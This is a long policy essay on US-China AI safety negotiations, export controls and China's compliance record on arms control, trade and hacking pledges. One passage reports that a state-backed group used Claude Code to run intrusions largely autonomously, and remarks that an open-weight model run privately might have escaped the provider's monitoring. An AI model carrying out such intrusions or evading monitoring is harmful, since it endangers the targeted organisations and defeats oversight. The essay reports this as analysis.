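Discussing AI risk and export controls together does make it easier to propose a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Carnegie analysis opposes any such deal and notes that the idea failed in 2024. The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) agrees. She argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that the two governments should keep AI risk out of their economic contest, because nobody should trade chip access for promises about dangers that cross borders.

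The chip trade complicates the second claim. In May the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one tier below the best, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University. Each could buy up to 75,000, or about 750,000 in all. But according to Harding, Nvidia still needed the Chinese government's approval that month to sell the H200. In November Bessent said that Chinese orders had been few because China was trying to build its own chips, AsiaOne reported.

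If Beijing were desperate for American computing power, it would presumably have let its companies buy the chips on offer. McGuire could reply that they have other ways to get computing power. He lists smuggling, renting chips in foreign data centers, and using American tools to make chips in China. Beijing may also care more about those tools, or about the best chips, than about the H200. Still, the slow sales suggest that Beijing sometimes puts independence from American suppliers ahead of access to them, which gives it less reason to use safety talks to get chips.

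After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua reported that Xi had asked for coordination on AI risks. Its account of the request did not mention chips, although Washington had tightened its restrictions on them three days earlier. Ng nevertheless counted AI chips and export controls among the big disputes still open at the meeting. Xi may have raised them in private or in the trade part of the talks.

### The terms that Beijing set in August

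Three weeks before the September talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published something like a Chinese opening position. The account often signals official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

The post contained two conditions. First, all parties should jointly draw a line between genuine security threats and mere technological competition. Second, Washington should prove that any rules would apply equally to American companies, and should investigate those companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict model releases and disclose risks.

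Most of the post was an attack on Anthropic. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) asked how a company convinced it was saving humanity had come to stand for overreach, surveillance and hegemony. It repeated a charge by China's industry ministry that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, sent users' locations and identities abroad without their consent. Yuyuan Tantian also described the "control" that Washington proposes as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

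This gives some support to each of the hawks' three claims. It supports the first because audits and investigations of American companies could delay American models. It supports the second because once the two governments have drawn a line between security and competition, Chinese negotiators can argue that export controls on ordinary commercial chips are about competition. It supports the third most strongly, since both conditions are about who writes the rules and whom they cover.

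The conditions may also have an innocent explanation. Any government would want to know that a rule applied to its rival's companies before applying it to its own, and American hawks ask the same of China. The Center for American Progress recommended accepting the first condition as a starting point for discussion and argued that the United States had largely met the second. Washington had already restricted some American models and exempted Chinese models that anyone can download. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers.

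That assessment is generous, because the audits do not begin until January 2028, it was unclear whether the federal government was investigating anyone, and the administration had kept its framework for reviewing models secret. Beijing had said it required the conditions for "substantive" discussions, but it attended the talks on 20 September even though the second had not visibly been met. Either it did not regard the session as substantive or it had never meant the conditions very literally.

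If Beijing had a careful plan to slow America, it would probably also have brought a proposal. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security center, thinks Beijing has been too passive. Just before the talks, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda or objectives, which had left the United States to shape many of the proposed items. Xiao's own suggestions include work against cyberattacks and biological misuse, shared expectations for testing before release, and contact points for emergencies, none of which would cap anyone's AI development.

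### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has been much more active in multilateral bodies. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 and won consensus at the UN General Assembly in 2024 for a resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, according to a Chinese account published by East View Press. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi spoke at its launch there in July 2026.

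Dodge and Hochberg see WAICO as a rival to the safety institutes that test frontier models for Britain and the United States. They think it could especially benefit a country in China's position by spreading technology to China and its allies while imposing "regulatory delay on the leader". Others in Washington see it as an answer to Pax Silica, the Trump administration's alliance for AI supply chains. Li proposed WAICO months before the administration announced Pax Silica, so it cannot have begun as a response, but the rivalry may well have affected how Beijing has developed it since.

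The part about spreading technology is well founded. Chinese officials present their AI diplomacy as help for poorer countries. Xi's speech at the launch emphasized openness, which most listeners took as support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This helps China's image and its AI companies, which specialize in such models.

The part about delay is much weaker. WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, has no power over American laboratories unless Washington gives it some, and Trump shows no sign of doing so. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). WAICO could still produce standards that other countries adopt and that American companies must meet to sell there. That would be a commercial gain for China, but it would hardly slow the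 training of the next American frontier model.

Beijing's global ambitions may make a bilateral deal less attractive. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts worry a framework between the two powers alone would undercut China's emphasis on the United Nations and its claim to speak for developing countries. If Beijing's main motive is image, it should prefer large conferences to private bargaining with Washington, and it generally has.

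### Does Beijing want anyone to pause?

Some hawks say that China wants a pause so that it can catch up. If so, Beijing should be eager to accept one, yet Treasury Secretary Bessent said in September that "the Chinese won't pause." Both claims can be true only if Beijing wants America alone to hold back.

Each government would want to slow the other's progress in the first of the two games described earlier, where the danger is small. In the second, where the danger is large, China would do better with mutual restraint than by racing alone. So the argument that Beijing is using the talks to slow American progress assumes that Beijing does not take the danger very seriously.

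There is a more subtle version in which both countries keep the agreement and China still gains. It depends on what they agree to limit. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead, as McGuire estimates, and that neither side cheats or copies the other:

| What both countries accept | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| No model more capable than today's best | China reaches the ceiling in about eight months and the lead disappears |
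| No further development at all | The lead stays as it is for as long as the freeze lasts |
| Development at half the usual speed | China needs about 16 months, instead of eight, to reach today's American level |

A cap on AI capability would restrain only the United States until China reached it. Hawks who fear this kind of pause have a sound argument that doesn't depend on Chinese bad faith. But they should worry much less about a freeze at current levels, which would favor the country that is ahead. For example, holding each country's stock of AI chips at its present size would heavily favor the United States, given McGuire's estimate that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. The claim that China wants a pause is therefore too vague to test unless someone specifies what kind of pause.

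Beijing's reaction when Americans offer to slow down is a test of whether it wants restraint by America alone. If it did, it could have supported the calls for restraint in the summer of 2026, when more than a thousand employees of American laboratories were asking for help to prepare for slower development and OpenAI's chief scientist was recommending voluntary slowdowns. Instead, in mid-September, the Foreign Ministry pushed back against the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. It wanted all parties to promote "open and inclusive" AI development.

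This is the best evidence against the slow-down argument. A determined hawk could reply that the ministry may have discouraged the whole subject because praising the idea would have led reporters to ask whether Chinese developers would slow down too. Beijing might also prefer to let American campaigners argue for a slowdown without a Chinese endorsement that would discredit them. But if praise and criticism both count as signs of the same plan, neither is much evidence for it.

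The remaining evidence for the argument is the Chinese demand that Washington regulate American companies more strictly. Zhong Yan made this demand in July, and Yuyuan Tantian made it in August. Stricter rules would probably slow those companies somewhat, and Chinese officials surely know that. But many Americans who have no wish to help China make the same demand, and so far the actual delays have come from Washington. The restrictions on Anthropic's models and on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did not result from an agreement with Beijing. According to Curi and Caputo, the administration has flatly rejected the industry's calls to slow development.

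Dodge and Hochberg also disagree with McGuire about whether Beijing wants arms control now. They think it does, because China is far enough behind. McGuire thinks China is close enough to expect to catch up, and that only a wide and frightening gap would make it willing to negotiate for even modest limits on American AI. Beijing's behavior since May fits McGuire's view better, because it has asked for dialogue, coordination and human control but has not publicly asked for a cap or a pause.

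China's domestic AI rules do little to settle whether Beijing is using the talks to slow American progress. The rules are extensive but have not dramatically slowed Chinese developers. One would expect that if Beijing wanted to slow only America, if it wanted to impress other countries, or if it was sincerely worried about AI risk but unwilling to fall further behind. Safety practice inside the companies is mixed. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by Thorbecke. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results with any release over the past year. If Beijing were mainly interested in its image, it could easily have improved it by ordering the other five to publish results.

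### The same suspicion in Beijing

According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese analysts have a matching theory about the United States. They think Washington has historically proposed negotiations and guardrails to hold others back when its technological lead was small, and relied on pressure when the lead was large. In their view, the Americans became interested in AI safety talks in 2026 because Chinese models were only months behind.

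The timing makes this theory somewhat plausible, though the fit is imperfect because Washington was tightening chip restrictions and offering talks in the same month. But Washington has a straightforward reason to want Chinese restraint, as Geopolitechs explains. If the United States reviews its most powerful models before release, American developers lose time, and Chinese developers gain on them unless Beijing introduces reviews too. Asking Beijing to do so is, from an American point of view, a request for equal treatment, but Beijing can easily see it as an attempt to make China share the burden of a problem with American models.

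Bessent's agenda could reinforce the suspicion. Before the September talks, he told Axios he expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models. The leading American laboratories mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies give theirs away. A rule against releasing dangerous open-weight models might be excellent for safety, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, but it would mainly restrict Chinese companies.

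American writers have given Beijing plenty to quote. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published on 14 May while Trump was in Beijing, argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and that only a limited time remains to set the conditions of the competition. Anthropic later said that the world would benefit from a verifiable way to pace AI development together. The two positions are consistent if the company fears both runaway AI and Chinese power, but a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that it wants everyone to slow down with America in front. China's official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, accused the company in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) of advising Washington on how to contain China's AI industry.

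Other Chinese commentators see an effort that extends beyond one company. A writer in China-US Focus describes restricted access to the most advanced American models as an "exclusive AI club" that preserves a technological lead, and concludes that China needs its own capabilities. An essay from Fudan University argues that Washington has moved from denying China key technologies to competing to dominate the whole AI ecosystem, by exporting American chips, models and standards to its partners. Xi has put the objection more diplomatically. Thorbecke points out that in a July speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and also asked for human control of AI.

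Some of this is ordinary propaganda, and a government that wanted an excuse to avoid limits would find it convenient. But parts of the theory are true by the Americans' own account. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead, and McGuire proposes widening it to 18 or 24 months before negotiating seriously. A Chinese official could understand both men correctly and believe that an agreement on American terms would leave China behind.

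Checking a frontier model thoroughly requires access to its code, training data and weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing would be used to spy on Chinese companies, and that Beijing would probably treat such deep inspection as a red line. The fear has some basis, since former American officials have recommended safety talks partly for what Washington could learn about Chinese AI. Chinese negotiators would more easily accept tests in which inspectors see only how a model responds. Those tests would reveal fewer secrets, but they would also do less to convince American hawks that China was keeping its word.

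## Has China kept its past arms control and technology promises?

Hawks who expect Beijing to cheat on an AI agreement often point to its record on past agreements. McGuire calls China's record of keeping arms control commitments poor. Dodge and Hochberg write that in trade, China takes the benefits of agreements and uses its power to escape the obligations. Neither article reviews individual cases, and China's record is more mixed than these summaries suggest.

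The US State Department reports to Congress each year on whether countries are keeping their arms control agreements. It finds a "violation" when American officials have determined that a state broke a binding obligation, and a "concern" when they have reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain uncertain. In the main text of the 2025 report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, the department finds Russia and North Korea in violation of several commitments but raises only concerns about China. The department is hardly neutral (it finds the United States in compliance with everything), and the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence, but the department has no motive to be lenient toward China.

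### Missile and nuclear exports

China's worst documented record is in missile exports. The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal arrangement among governments to restrict sales of missiles and missile parts. China never joined, but it promised in 1991 and 1992 to follow the rules, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The United States imposed sanctions in 1993 over missile parts sent to Pakistan, and China repeated its promise in 1994.

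In November 2000, China made a more formal commitment not to export restricted missile components and technology. In return, the Clinton administration waived sanctions for past sales to Pakistan and Iran and resumed processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). Less than ten months later, the Bush administration imposed new sanctions because China had "apparently violated" the pledge by transferring technology to Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. Beijing denied this. China had also promised to publish export control rules for missile technology, but did not do so until August 2002.

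The missile regime has no inspectors, so what outsiders know about breaches comes from intelligence agencies or seized cargo. China largely stopped selling the kinds of complete missiles that had worried Washington most, but the trade in parts and materials continued. In 2023 and 2024 the United States sanctioned several Chinese companies for supplying Pakistan's ballistic missile program. In a November 2025 white paper carried by China Daily, Beijing says it investigates violations promptly and trains exporters to follow the rules. Outsiders often can't tell whether the government approved a sale, ignored it or missed it. A limit on AI would raise the same difficulty, because most of the developers it covered would be companies.

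China did better on a narrower nuclear promise. In October 1997 it told Washington it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran and would finish only two small projects already under way. It dropped a planned uranium conversion plant, which Iran later built itself using Chinese designs. In exchange, President Clinton allowed a stalled agreement on civilian nuclear trade with China to take effect. American officials have generally accepted that Beijing kept its word. But after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, China sold Pakistan more reactors, and Washington rejected its argument that an older contract covered them.

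### Nuclear testing at Lop Nur

Nuclear testing is the case with the most at stake. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, two months after the last of its 45 known tests, and says it has not tested since. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests by then, so China was giving up the chance to close a large gap in experience. If it has kept this promise, it has accepted a real military disadvantage for thirty years.

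The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that a worldwide network of more than 300 stations monitors for explosions and detected all six North Korean tests. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Nine of them, including China and the United States, have not ratified it.

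In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, accused China of conducting a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it. This was the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations under the test ban, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. DiNanno also said that China was preparing tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT (the Hiroshima bomb's yield was about 15,000 tons). A second official, Christopher Yeaw, then released some of the evidence, which was that a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. Yeaw saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", as quoted in OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

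China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation groundless, without explaining the tremor, and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. The claim about a pretext was somewhat plausible, because President Trump had announced three months earlier that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries.

Independent specialists have not settled the matter:

- The organization that runs the monitoring network found two very small events twelve seconds apart. It can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these were far below that, so it could not say what caused them.
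- NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal at the right time whose shape could fit an explosion. But an earthquake can look similar when only one good station records it, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the claim.
- Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched three days of data from the region for weak signals that resembled past events, and found 30 candidates. Most occurred during the day and in places with a history of such activity, which suggests mining and industry.
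- Satellite images neither supported nor disproved the allegation, according to an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that International Business Times UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* cited.

The American theory is that China muffled the shock by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method called decoupling. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that put the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock like that at Lop Nur. A 300-ton explosion would look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. Such a test could be worth hiding, since explosions between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve warhead designs. But decoupling would be hard to do well. Kitov estimates that a 1,000-ton test needs a cavity about 20 meters in radius, and that radioactive gas could still escape through cracks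 in hard rock and reveal the test.

*Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish research institute PISM, mentions two other possible explanations for the tremor, a large conventional explosion or a permitted experiment in which no chain reaction takes place. The State Department's unclassified report of April 2025, almost five years after the tremor, identified no new problem with China's moratorium, though the secret annexes may have. The public evidence makes a test plausible but does not prove it.

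The treaty's design contributes a lot to the dispute. It bans explosions far smaller than the network can reliably identify, and the inspections meant to resolve doubtful cases are not available. China has certainly not resumed the large tests that the network would detect. A limit on AI could avoid part of this problem if negotiators set it at a level where inspectors could recognize a violation. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

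### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. China joined in 1984, and the State Department believes it had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would mean it broke the treaty for several years. China denies ever having had such a program. It has filed the treaty's voluntary annual declarations every year since 1989, more consistently than many members, but the department says China has never mentioned in them two former production sites or its current military-related research on marine toxins. Four decades after China joined, the department still does not have enough information to say whether China destroyed its old stocks.

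The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, who have visited China's chemical industry hundreds of times. China also declared former production facilities and destroyed or converted them under international supervision. American officials still have doubts, mainly about older activities that China may not have declared and about research on toxins and drug-based agents. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member has ever done so. The inspections therefore provide good evidence about declared factories but very little about any undeclared laboratories.

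### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary spying on governments. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials signaled that they were preparing sanctions.

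In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that the 72 groups it tracked and believed were based in China were breaking into about 90 percent fewer networks than two years earlier. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye credited several causes, including the American charges, publicity and Xi's reorganization of the military. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect.

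By late 2018, American officials said China had broken the pledge. In December the Justice Department charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from technology companies and the firms that managed their computer networks. Beijing accused Washington of fabricating the case. The charges covered activity from 2006 to 2018, so at least one group may never have stopped. Some American analysts think China's military cut back its hacking and the intelligence service took it over with more skill. The trade war had also begun by then, which gave Beijing less reason to protect its relationship with Washington.

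Hawks and safety advocates can both cite China's 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft. China probably changed its behavior under a specific threat, which is more than many people expected at the time, but the improvement didn't last. Violations were also hard to prove because the pledge covered theft for commercial rivals but not for army laboratories, and the same stolen blueprint might go to either.

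In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to hack about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. The tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work by itself, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Dodge and Hochberg point out that China's premier had proposed WAICO only a few months earlier, and they use the contrast to argue that Beijing will exploit American AI while it talks about restraint.

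That is a fair reason to distrust Chinese speeches. It is weaker evidence that China breaks agreements, because no AI agreement existed and the campaign would have violated the 2015 pledge only if its purpose was commercial. Some security researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its claims. How Anthropic found the campaign is at least as relevant to verification as the hypocrisy. The hackers were using a model on servers that Anthropic could monitor. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic might not have detected them.

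### Trade promises

In the trade deal of January 2020, China made an easily measured promise to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics compared the targets with trade statistics and found that China made about 57 percent of the total purchases it had promised, and bought none of the extra $200 billion.

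The shortfall in China's purchases under the Phase One trade deal should not be blamed entirely on bad faith, because the pandemic began almost as soon as the deal was signed and Boeing's best-selling airliner was grounded for most of the first year. But the targets were probably unrealistic even without these disruptions, and Beijing agreed to them. The deal allowed the United States to respond with tariffs, but it never imposed any over the missed purchases and did not open a formal investigation until October 2025. China did carry out most of the deal's technical commitments on farm trade, such as approving American meat plants, but these were easier to meet than the purchase targets.

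China's record at the World Trade Organization, which it joined in 2001, is better than its reputation. It cut its tariffs largely as promised, and when other members brought formal complaints, it usually changed the rule at issue. In 2018, Bacchus, Lester and Zhu of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favors free trade, examined 22 completed disputes and found that China had moved toward opening its market in all but one. Ignoring a ruling against it would have exposed China to legal retaliation.

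The Office of the US Trade Representative considers this much too generous. It argues that China obeys rulings narrowly while using subsidies, informal pressure and state-owned companies to get the same result by other means. Much of that is true. The World Trade Organization ruled against China's restrictions on foreign payment cards in 2012, but American Express did not win approval to process domestic payments until 2020. China also took until 2016 to report subsidies by its local governments. The problem Dodge and Hochberg describe is therefore real, but it is mostly evasion in areas where the rules were vague or the information was hard to get. China complied fairly well with rules that were clear.

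### Hotlines

Crisis hotlines between the United States and China have worked badly when the two governments most needed them. The governments set up a link between their leaders in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls for about twelve hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. His ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

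Around the 2020 US election, China's top general took two calls from his American counterpart, Mark Milley, who wanted to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. But the arrangements for such calls create no real duty to answer. Chinese leaders seem to treat a conversation as a favor they can withdraw, while American officials tend to regard it as a safety measure.

Custom did little to settle a 2026 dispute over how much warning China should give before a missile test. China test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine on 6 July, and an American official complained that the countries China had warned got "only two hours' notice at best", according to *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China said it had given advance notice and acted responsibly. The two countries have no agreement on how many hours' notice is enough, and their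 new AI incident channel also lacks a set notice period.

### Does compliance follow verification?

Sorting the cases by how clear the promise was, whether outsiders could check it and what a breach would cost gives a rough pattern:

| Promise | Specific? | Could outsiders check? | Penalty for breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End new nuclear work with Iran (1997) | Yes | Mostly | Loss of US nuclear trade | Largely kept |
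| Restrict missile exports (2000) | Mostly | Through intelligence | US sanctions | Complete missiles mostly stopped, parts did not |
| No nuclear tests (1996) | Yes | Above about 500 tons | None fixed | No large test; a small one alleged |
| No biological weapons (1984) | Partly | No | None in practice | Past program suspected; current doubts |
| No chemical weapons (1997) | Yes | At declared sites | Possible UN action | Declared plants dealt with; doubts about research |
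| No commercial hacking (2015) | Partly | Partly | Threat of sanctions | Intrusions fell, then breaches alleged |
| Buy more US goods (2020) | Yes | Fully | Tariffs, never used | Missed badly |
| WTO tariffs and rulings (2001) | Yes | Mostly | Legal retaliation | Mostly kept, often narrowly |
| Crisis hotlines (1998, 2008) | No | Yes | None | Unreliable |

China has kept its promises best when they were clear, outsiders could check compliance, and a breach would have consequences. The trade purchases are the exception. Everyone could see the shortfall month by month, but this didn't get China to comply, partly because the United States never used the penalty it had negotiated. An agreement needs someone willing to respond to breaches as well as a way to detect them.

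China had agreed to stop producing CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later detected new emissions, and in 2019 Rigby and colleagues traced a rise of about 7,000 tons a year to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions soon returned to roughly their earlier level. Foreign scientists had detected the violation without entering China. But the culprits were apparently small private manufacturers, and Beijing lost little by shutting them down.

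The table calls for caution because it partly reflects what outsiders know. Where nobody could check, the last column contains suspicions, and China may have behaved better or much worse than it appears. Governments also choose what to sign. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little they weren't already willing to do. If so, China's good record on tariffs, which it cut largely for its own economic reasons, is weak evidence of how it would treat a limit on a technology it considers central to national power.

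China's record is still a stronger argument for verification than against agreements. It gives Washington no reason to accept an unverified promise on AI, and McGuire would be right to reject one, but it doesn't show that China cheats whatever the terms. The hawks can still argue that an AI limit would tempt Beijing to cheat more than almost any other promise in the table. Only the test ban comes close to showing how China would act under that much temptation. If American officials could prove the Lop Nur allegation, that evidence would be discouraging, because China would have cheated on the promise that demanded the most of it, in the one range of yields where it expected not to be caught.

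### Arms control as a struggle

China's military writers give a further reason to doubt that Beijing would accept a strict agreement. According to McGuire, leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army describe arms control as a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages. They also argue that Soviet concessions in talks with the United States contributed to Moscow's decline. China voiced a similar suspicion in 1963, the year before it tested its first bomb. When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban most nuclear tests, Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud that would preserve their monopoly.

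Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, heard a version of this view in Beijing in 2026. He remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination. A Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Beall told the story in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*.

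The reply is doubtful as history, because economic failure and nationalism did far more than any treaty to end the Soviet Union. It is also a single remark by an unnamed person. But if Chinese leaders believe it, American appeals to the successes of Cold War arms control may backfire. Beall described himself as a skeptic of broad cooperation, but he still recommended narrow coordination on weaponized and runaway AI, with hard competition on everything else. He recommended this because many of the officials he met understood that a Chinese accident would endanger Beijing too.

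The doctrine is a better reason to expect hard bargaining from China than to expect cheating. A government that sees arms control as a contest will sign only what benefits it, but it may then have good reason to comply. American hawks think in much the same way. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an AI agreement only if it gains an advantage, and they want the United States to seek its own advantage by denying China technology. Beijing's complaints about American conduct also have a factual basis. In a November 2025 white paper published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing accuses a "certain country" of undermining arms control by withdrawing from agreements, and the United States has left several.

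### The nuclear talks that stopped in 2024

The same outlook affects whether talks happen. American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. On 17 July 2024, China's Foreign Ministry announced that it would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that Washington had approved several arms packages since the first meeting, including $360 million in drones and loitering munitions. The State Department replied that linking arms control talks to Taiwan arms sales undermined stability and raised the risk of an arms race.

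Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favors arms control, Kulacki (2024) points out that both delegations had left the November meeting disappointed. The Americans wanted to learn about China's nuclear forces and felt they had learned nothing new. The Chinese saw no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". After unofficial talks in Shanghai four months later, one veteran Chinese participant said he had "lost heart". Kulacki also notes that China sent 17 people to Shanghai and insisted on a session for young scholars, which suggests that its government had not given up on arms control.

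China broke no promise by stopping the nuclear talks, since it had not committed to a second round. But an AI agreement would need regular meetings to interpret inspections and settle disputes, and Beijing has shown that it will suspend security talks over Taiwan. It may soon have reason to do so again. In May 2026 Trump was holding back an arms package for Taiwan that Reuters valued at $14 billion, and called it "a very good negotiating chip", according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. If Trump approves the package, China could suspend the AI dialogue too, unless the two governments have agreed beforehand to keep inspections running during a quarrel.

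Some contact on nuclear weapons has since resumed. According to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), CNN reported in October 2026 that American and Chinese officials had discussed visits to each other's nuclear facilities, including US national laboratories, and that China had raised the idea first. The Chinese news site Guancha said the two sides had also discussed test sites, but stressed that the talks were informal and that Reuters could not confirm them. A guided tour would reveal much less than an inspection, and a visit to Lop Nur now would probably reveal little about a small explosion in 2020. But it would be the first time Beijing had let American officials look around the site where they accuse it of cheating.

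## Would limits bind the United States more tightly than China?

Some hawks would object to an AI agreement even if China's record were spotless, because they expect the United States to comply more fully than China, a problem known as asymmetric compliance. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the rule of law largely makes Americans obey a treaty, while members of the Chinese Communist Party ensure that nobody in China has to obey it. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, predict that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" and warn the United States against constraining itself.

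Suppose both governments accept the same ceiling on the compute used in a training run, and Congress writes it into law with penalties. Company lawyers would tell executives to stay under the ceiling, and if the executives ignored them, an employee might go to a regulator or a reporter. An administration that wanted to break the agreement would need money from Congress and help from companies whose staff can talk to the press.

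In China, the courts and the legislature answer to the Party. Its leaders could order a laboratory to exceed the ceiling, tell the regulator to ignore the violation, and prosecute anyone who disclosed the order for leaking state secrets. Chinese newspapers would not report it. The ceiling would then bind American laboratories, while Chinese laboratories could exceed it whenever the Party wanted. Chinese leaders presumably know this, which would make them more eager to sign.

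The argument is sound but incomplete, because it assumes that foreign inspectors cannot make up for the lack of domestic scrutiny in China. The United States would have to hide a violation from inspectors and many of its own citizens, while China would only have to hide one from inspectors. Detecting violations would therefore depend more on inspection in China. Inspection would also be more valuable to Washington, since with equal access Americans would learn more about a closed country than the Chinese would learn about an open one. That may be one reason for Beijing to resist inspection.

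How tightly limits would bind the United States depends partly on Congress. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not make Texas obey an international court's ruling, because Congress had not turned the treaty obligation into domestic law. An AI deal that a president made alone might bind American companies only loosely until Congress passed a law to carry it out, as it did for chemical weapons in 1998.

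The claim that limits would bind China loosely also has an exception. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail, concedes that Chinese regulators can lack the independence to uphold national law consistently, let alone a treaty, but notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civil nuclear plants in China and works with regulators inside Party-led ministries. This is encouraging evidence that Chinese regulators are competent to carry out an agreement. It is weaker evidence that China would resist the temptation to cheat, because China already has nuclear weapons and chooses which plants to offer for inspection.

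### The arithmetic of a secret

Some invented numbers make the asymmetry concrete. Suppose that 1,000 people know about a secret program that breaks the agreement, that each decides independently whether to expose it, and that p is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. Then:

chance of exposure within t years = 1 − (1 − p)^(1,000 × t)

An American insider might have a 0.1 percent chance of exposing a secret program each year. A Chinese insider, who faces prison and has no free press to contact, might have a 0.01 percent chance. If each program had 1,000 insiders who acted independently, the chance of exposure within a year would be about 63 percent for the American program and 10 percent for the Chinese one.

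Nobody has measured these rates in either country's AI laboratories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, did estimate rates for three American secrets that eventually came out, including PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. They ran from about 0.0004 to 0.025 percent per person per year. Applying the same formula to 1,000 insiders gives:

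| Yearly chance per insider | Exposed within 1 year | Exposed within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (illustrative, United States) | 63% | 99% |
| 0.025% (highest Grimes estimate) | 22% | 71% |
| 0.01% (illustrative, China) | 10% | 39% |
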